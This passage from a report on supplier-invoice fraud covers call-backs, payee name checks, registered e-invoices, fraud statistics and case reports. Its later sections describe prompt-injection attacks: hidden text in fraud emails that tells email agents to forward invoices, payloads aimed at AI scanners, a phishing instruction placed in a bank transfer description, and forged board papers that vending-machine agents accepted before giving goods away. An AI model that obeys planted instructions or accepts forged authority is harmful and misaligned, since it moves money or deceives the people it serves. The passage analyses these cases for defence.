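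Chauhan also thinks businesses are alert to strangers who ask them to change a supplier's account, but less so to invoices sent from a real supplier's hacked mailbox. A company that calls to check only when something looks suspicious will often not call about such an invoice. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey by Yooz, a company that sells invoice-processing software. In the survey, 49% of respondents had approved or almost approved an unusual payment request without extra verification because it seemed to come from a trusted source.

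It would be safer to let ordinary code decide when to call the supplier. If the account on the invoice differs from the account in the master file, the code can hold the payment until an employee has spoken to them, however trustworthy the email looks. An agent that read the invoice shouldn't choose the telephone number or record the outcome of the call, since planted text could influence both.

A call-back can still fail if the attacker has already changed the telephone number in the buyer's records, or if the person who answers is part of the fraud. Call-backs also take time, although the number of calls should be manageable when most suppliers keep the same account for years. The independence of the telephone number is a good reason to use call-backs, but neither accounting guide measures how many false requests they stop.

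### Checking the name on the account

Banks can provide another outside check. When a customer in the UK sets up a payment, their bank uses a service called Confirmation of Payee to send the payee's name and account number to the bank that holds the account. That bank replies that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that it can't check. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, before a customer authorises a transfer.

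For the $5,000 invoice with a changed account, the result of the bank's name check depends on where the buyer gets the name. If the buyer sends the supplier's name from the master file and the attacker's account is in another name, the bank should report a mismatch. But if an agent copies both the name and the account number from the invoice, the attacker can supply a matching pair, and the bank would confirm the match.

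A thief might also open an account under a company name that closely resembles the supplier's. Honest suppliers may trade under a different name from the one on their account, which produces warnings that somebody has to resolve. The bank normally warns the customer rather than refusing the payment, so the customer can go ahead anyway, as could an agent with permission to dismiss the warning.

The EU rules let business customers opt out of the check when they submit payments in a batch, which is how many accounts payable departments pay suppliers. A company that opts out could still verify each account when it adds the supplier to the master file, but it then depends on nobody changing the file before the payment is sent.

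A name check with the bank shows who holds the account, and a call-back to the supplier shows whether it asked for payment there. Neither shows whether the goods arrived, so the buyer still needs the match.

### Invoices registered with the government

Some governments require suppliers to send invoices through an official platform that checks and registers each one. Italy has required this for most domestic invoices between businesses since 2019. Tax authorities introduced these systems to collect sales taxes, but the registered invoice also gives the buyer an outside record. An Italian buyer can compare an emailed PDF with the registered version, and a stranger who imitates a supplier by email would have no registered version to show.

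Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, expects direct invoicing between companies' systems to reduce fraud significantly and nearly eliminate the risk from AI-generated fakes. ICAEW gives no measurements to support this. His prediction is plausible for invoices from impostors, but a thief who has taken over a supplier's system could send a false invoice through the official channel.

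The supplier also writes the registered invoice, so registration, like a signature, shows who sent the invoice but not whether the goods were ordered or delivered. An instruction planted in a free-text field, such as the description of the goods, would still reach an agent that read that field.

### What the fraud figures count

The best-known fraud statistics come from three American organisations that count in different ways. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counts complaints from victims. For 2024, it recorded 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate or take over a business email account to divert payments. Reported losses were about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. The total includes frauds unrelated to supplier invoices, such as diverted payments for house purchases, and excludes losses that victims never noticed or never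 reported.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners against their own organisations, with a median loss of $145,000. In about a fifth of the cases, the investigators thought the main weakness was that someone had overridden existing controls. This suggests that overrides deserve as much attention as the matching rules, but the cases cover all kinds of insider fraud and include only fraud that was discovered.

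The ACFE also publishes an estimate, based on the investigators' opinion rather than measurement, that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud. Jans and colleagues quoted the same 5% from the 2006 report and applied it to the American gross domestic product to get a loss of about $662 billion. But gross domestic product isn't the total revenue of all organisations, so this method wouldn't give an accurate total even if the 5% were correct.

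The Association for Financial Professionals surveys corporate treasury staff, who manage their companies' cash. In its 2025 survey, 79% said their organisation had experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2024. That figure includes cheque fraud and other methods, and each organisation counts once, however many attempts it noticed.

Software vendors publish surveys too, and their results tend to favour the products they sell. Yooz surveyed 750 Americans in finance, accounting or accounts payable for its 2026 study. Its headline figure of 70% combines people whose employer had faced an attempted payment fraud within two years with people who "could not rule one out". The second group makes the figure useless as a measure of attempts, because a careful person can hardly ever be sure there were none.

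Among the organisations that knew of an attempt, 28% had lost money, and 39% of those incidents cost $50,000 or more. Yooz also compared teams by how they process invoices:

| How the team processes invoices | Known fraud attempts that led to a loss |
|---|---|
| Mostly by hand | 42% |
| Mixture of manual and automated | 22% |
| Highly automated | 30% |

The mixed teams did best, so the results don't support the claim that more automation means less fraud. People may catch some false invoices that software lets through, which would be a reason to keep human review of exceptions. But the teams may also have differed in size, in how many attacks they received or in how many they noticed.

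Differences in how many fraud attempts companies notice could produce such results on their own. Suppose two companies each receive ten false invoices and pay two of them. The first notices all ten, so it reports losses in 20% of known attempts. The second notices the two it paid but only two of the eight failed attempts, so it reports 50%, even though both companies lost money equally often. This matters for the Yooz survey because Lagonsin reports that 63% of teams using AI had detected fraud attempts, compared with 30% of other teams.

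*Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, which PYMNTS produced in November 2026 with the payments software company Bottomline, has a similar weakness. It draws on a survey of 150 American treasury and finance executives. Of the teams with mostly or somewhat automated verification, 65% said they stopped at least 90% of fraud attempts before a loss. The published summary links automation to stronger prevention but gives no figure for teams that verify by hand. The executives also couldn't count frauds they never discovered, which would lower the true share of attempts stopped. Only 12% strongly agreed that their approval controls kept up with the speed and volume of payments.

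Medius, another vendor of invoice software, found that 44% of businesses had been targets of invoice fraud, according to ICAEW. This is well below the 79% from the Association for Financial Professionals, partly because it covers a single type of fraud. Neither percentage is the share of false invoices, which a company would need to estimate how much better matching could save.

This evidence hardly covers prompt injection. The Journal of Accountancy guide warns that companies using agents to manage purchases may be vulnerable to it, and cites a 2025 report by Adversa, an AI security company, that attributes over 30% of AI security failures to it. That percentage covers AI systems in general, not invoices. The fraud figures show that criminals often target business payments and that many succeed. They don't separate invoices that passed a three-way match from those that skipped it, or payments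 that agents prepared from those that people prepared, so they can't show how much matching reduces losses, with or without planted instructions.

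## Case reports of invoice fraud and injected content

Case reports can give details that the fraud surveys leave out, such as which value was false and which records the victim held. Prosecutors describe thefts, email security companies describe attempts they detected, and researchers and journalists describe tests they ran themselves. Few of them report whether anybody compared the document with a record, so readers mostly have to infer what a check would have caught.

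### Money that Google and Facebook really owed

Between 2013 and 2015, Google and Facebook sent more than $120 million to bank accounts controlled by Evaldas Rimasauskas. Both companies regularly bought hardware from Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019), Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the manufacturer and opened accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees at Google and Facebook then followed instructions in emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's staff, and sent money owed for genuine goods and services to the new accounts.

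Prosecutors didn't name the victims, but Facebook and Google confirmed to Roberts (2017), in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam*, that it was them. *Man involved in scheme that bilked Facebook and Google* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that about $23 million came from Google and $98 million from Facebook.

Roberts writes that Facebook had paid false invoices. According to the prosecutors, however, the debts were real, and the forged invoices they mention went to banks. If the prosecutors are right, the buyers probably had purchase orders and goods receipts for what they paid for. The table shows the probable results of several checks, all of them inferred. The name check assumes a service like those that European banks now offer.

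| Check | Record it uses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | Purchase order and goods receipt | Passes, because the goods were genuine |
| Account comparison | Supplier master file | Fails, unless staff had already changed the stored account |
| Name check by the bank | Name on the receiving account | Passes, because the Latvian company had the supplier's name |
| Call to the supplier | Telephone number already on file | Fails, because the real supplier would deny the change |

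The master file could therefore have exposed the fraud, provided nobody updated it from the emails. Google told Roberts that it had detected a fraud "against our vendor management team". That team may well have maintained suppliers' details, so its staff could have replaced the stored account, and every later payment would then have matched the file. This is a guess, because Google didn't say in its statement what the team did, and Facebook mentioned only the recovery of its money and its cooperation with investigators.

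The banks also had a chance to notice the fraud. Rimasauskas arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters supporting the transfers, with what appeared to be company stamps and the signatures of executives at the two buyers. Fortune (2017) reported after his arrest that prosecutors believed he wanted to conceal the fraud from the banks. A bank that compared a transfer with these papers would have found that they matched, but the papers came from the person receiving the money. A call to one of the executives could have exposed the forgery, whereas a clerk in accounts payable might have confirmed the payment in good faith.

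Rimasauskas told the court that he had posed as a Quanta employee, opened the accounts and signed false documents for the banks. A prosecutor said the government did not allege that he directly induced the companies to pay, so somebody else may have written the emails. The judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution. Google says it got its money back and Facebook says it recovered most of what it paid, so the final loss was far below $120 million.

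In another American case, an indictment published by Wellsville Sun (2024) alleges that the defendants used four sham companies, with names such as Nationwide Chemicals, to trick thousands of large businesses into paying fraudulent invoices. If a business had ordered nothing from the company that billed it, even a two-way match would have caught the invoice, because there was no purchase order to match. But once a clerk had added the company to the master file, comparing account numbers would have found nothing wrong, because the account on the invoice belonged to that company.

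### A million emails and an invented conversation

From 3 to 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails sent to trick companies into paying a false invoice of nearly $50,000. The attacker posed as the chief executive or another senior manager at the recipient's company. The invoice was for an annual subscription from ServiceNow, a software company. Below it, the attacker added an invented conversation about the purchase between the executive and ServiceNow's president. The attacker told accounts payable that the executive had already approved the invoice.

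Microsoft gives no figure for payments or losses, so this is an observed attempt. Microsoft also doesn't report any text aimed at AI agents. A simple lookup in the company's trusted records, here its purchase orders and master file, should have been enough to hold the payment. A company that had never bought from ServiceNow would have had no entry for it in either record. A genuine customer might have had entries in both, but the bank account on the invoice would have differed from the stored one.

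The attacker apparently hoped that an executive's approval would replace the lookup. The conversation is the kind of invented evidence that Chauhan, the fraud lawyer, had warned about. To prevent such fraud, Microsoft mostly advises using its own email and browser security products. These can reduce how many false invoices arrive, but a company still needs to check those that get through.

Sublime Security, an email security company, describes a similar $50,000 attempt that targeted an accounts payable employee at a large university. The attacker made the first message in the thread look 20 days old. Sublime also warns that attackers may impersonate a trusted third party to get a copy of an old invoice, then replace the bank details. This would be harder to catch than an invented invoice, because the order number, quantities and prices could be genuine. Comparing the bank account with the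 master file should still reveal the change. If the university had already paid the original, its payment records would also show that the copy was a duplicate.

### A hidden instruction in an $88,000 invoice fraud

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud that also targeted AI agents. The company reported on the campaign on 26 October, according to its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. Trent (2026) summarises the findings in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

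The emails usually went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's employer and included invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. A fake email thread made the request look like part of a longer discussion, and an expiring 10% discount gave the controller a reason to hurry.

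Each email also contained instructions that a person couldn't see but an agent could read. The instructions were to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an address at the controller's company that appeared to belong to accounts payable. Trent suggests this could put the invoice into an automated payment process or in front of an employee who expected such messages.

No agent is known to have acted on this instruction. Sublime tested several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and others recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent gives no numbers for these tests. He also reports no payment by any of the companies, so the campaign counts as an observed attempt, like the one in August.

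Forwarding the email would make the invoice look as if it came from the controller, so an accounts payable clerk might check it less carefully than one from a stranger. Forwarding could also defeat Microsoft's suggested precaution of hiding a payables agent's mailbox from suppliers. If a controller's email agent can forward messages to that mailbox, an invoice could reach the payables agent before any person has read it. The attacker would have to guess the address, but accounts payable mailboxes often have predictable names.

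Reconciliation wouldn't detect the forwarding, because the hidden text changed no value on the invoice. It could still stop the theft, because the attacker needed a payment. A company that had ordered nothing from the cybersecurity supplier would have no order to match to the invoice. If there was a genuine order, the attacker would still need the money to go to an account not in the company's records. This is again an inference, and it assumes that the controller couldn't override a failed match. The choice of the controller as recipient suggests that the attacker was counting on their authority to do so.

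### Planted text with other targets

Payment agents are still an unusual target. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (June 2026) wrote that almost all the prompt injection Sublime had been seeing in real attacks was an attempt to trick AI security tools into clearing an email. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an example from September 2025, in which an email supposedly delivering an invoice from Booking.com contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify the message as harmless.

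If such an attack succeeds, the false invoice reaches the buyer's staff or agent, but it still has to match the buyer's records. That check would give the same result whether or not the scanner had flagged the invoice.

Hidden text is also poor evidence of an attack on an agent. Wescott, a researcher, told IT Brew about phishing emails padded with tiny, innocuous text, apparently meant to make an AI filter classify the whole message as harmless. Wescott saw a few dozen unique cases in one week but said, "We did not see it work." In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters familiar from prompt injection research, but for another purpose. Counting every email with invisible characters as a prompt injection attempt would therefore exaggerate how often attackers try to instruct AI.

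Some attackers do target agents. Barracuda, another security company, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Earlier in the year, Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). An agent limited to payees in a company's master file couldn't make such a payment unless the attacker was already on the list.

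A company can check the price of a part against a purchase order, but it has no record to contradict other planted text, such as a claim that a platform is "leading". Turrin, in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, describes a published PDF about bank deposits that contained hidden instructions to promote a company called RWA.io as the leading platform. Turrin tested four chatbots on the document and concluded that the attack had worked on two. A third also answered "RWA.io", but warned that the file contained hidden instructions.

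Eftsure, a vendor of payment protection, says in *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* that the most worrying examples so far come from software development. In one, text hidden on a web page could rewrite the settings of Amazon's Kiro coding agent and run code on a developer's computer, despite a prompt that was supposed to require approval. The flaw resembles the one Dongol analysed in GitHub's Copilot, though neither involves an invoice.

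None of these accounts includes a confirmed loss from an instruction planted in an invoice. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported in May that only a handful of victims of prompt injection of any kind had been documented. A company may have lost money this way without making it public.

### An outsider's text in a bank's own records

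A test at the Dutch bank bunq shows how planted text can enter a record that a company would normally trust. The bank's app includes an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe an attack that their security company, Blue41, tried on the assistant.

The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put an instruction in the payment description. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant a routine question about recent transactions, it retrieved the records, including the description, and showed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. A fraudster could make such a message convincing because the assistant can mention the customer's real transactions and its reply appears inside the bank's app.

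This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme report no attack on a real customer. A crude attempt triggered the assistant's existing guardrails, but the successful text was hard to distinguish from an ordinary payment description. The testers and the bank later confirmed that their changes had fixed the problem. Blue41 sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the bank's cooperation makes the result more credible.

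The relevant record was the bank's list of transactions. The bank can vouch for the amount and the sending account, but the sender wrote the description. So the list is a trusted record for only some fields, much like the order histories in the ROPE tests. Checking the transfer against the list would have confirmed only that it took place. The description would have matched too, because the assistant had read it from the same list.

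Record closure wouldn't have prevented this either. It controls what the agent writes, and here an outsider wrote to the record through an ordinary transfer. The harm also came from the assistant's reply, which reconciliation doesn't cover. Vissers and Van hamme recommend keeping fields out of the model's context when the task doesn't need them. This could work well in accounts payable. Code that compares an invoice with an order needs the price, quantity and account, so it can ignore free-text descriptions that a supplier may have written. The agent would need to see those descriptions only when somebody had to resolve an exception.

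### Forged board papers for a vending machine

An agent has also accepted false documents in a trial with real money. In 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test Claudius, an agent that ran a vending machine in their office. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Within days, the reporters had persuaded it to drop every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away.

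Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius, which went back to refusing discounts for a while. But a reporter named Long produced a PDF that seemed to show the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff. Long also supplied fake minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales, according to the Journal's account in To Vima. Both agents accepted the documents as genuine, according to Slashdot.

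The best record to check the papers against would have been Anthropic's own decision about who could change the agents' authority. A public register of companies might have exposed the false incorporation, but it wouldn't normally contain board minutes. Neither account describes any such check. If ordinary code had kept Seymour's authority in settings that the agents couldn't change, the papers would not have affected it, though they might still have influenced the prices unless code controlled those too.

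Seymour, the supervisor, read the same forged papers as Claudius and reached the same conclusion, which is a small example of the problem with using one model to check another. A person might also have believed the papers, but could have asked Anthropic about them. Reporters ran the trial as a deliberate test, with unusual freedom to keep trying, and it involved no supplier invoices. The Journal's headline in the AI Incident Database puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, while Slashdot's summary says the business ended more than $1,000 in the red.

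### Why cases cannot give rates

These cases show that certain attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed. Calculating a success rate would require counting every attempt, including those nobody noticed. Prosecutors usually investigate after somebody has lost money. Email security companies see messages arrive, but may not learn what the recipient did next. Researchers have more reason to publish a test that worked than one that didn't. A percentage based on all these cases would depend mostly on who had chosen to publish.

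Victims can also keep losses quiet. Google and Facebook sent Rimasauskas more than $100 million, but Roberts found no disclosure of the fraud in either company's public records. People close to the companies suggested that Google and Facebook hadn't considered it important enough to report to investors. Roberts adds that many executives avoid discussing such attacks because of the stigma and because they fear encouraging other criminals. A smaller company that lost $5,000 to a false invoice would have even less reason to announce it.

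Prompt injection may be especially easy to miss. If an agent pays an invoice that contains a false account number and hidden text, the buyer may notice only the false account number and record the case as ordinary invoice fraud. To find out whether the hidden text affected the payment, an investigator would need the original file and a log of what the agent read and did.

Nor does the lack of a confirmed loss put a useful upper limit on the risk. Suppose researchers send n independent attacks, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

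(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for large n

After 1,000 failed attacks, this gives an upper limit of about 0.3%. For the October campaign, n would be the number of emails that reached an agent with permission to forward them. Nobody has published that number, or confirmed that every attempt failed.

Case reports also leave out the legitimate invoices that a check delays, so they can't be used to measure how much checking disrupts ordinary payments. If a Google employee had held a payment to Quanta, called the company and confirmed that it had changed banks, there would have been no crime to prosecute and the delay would have gone unreported.
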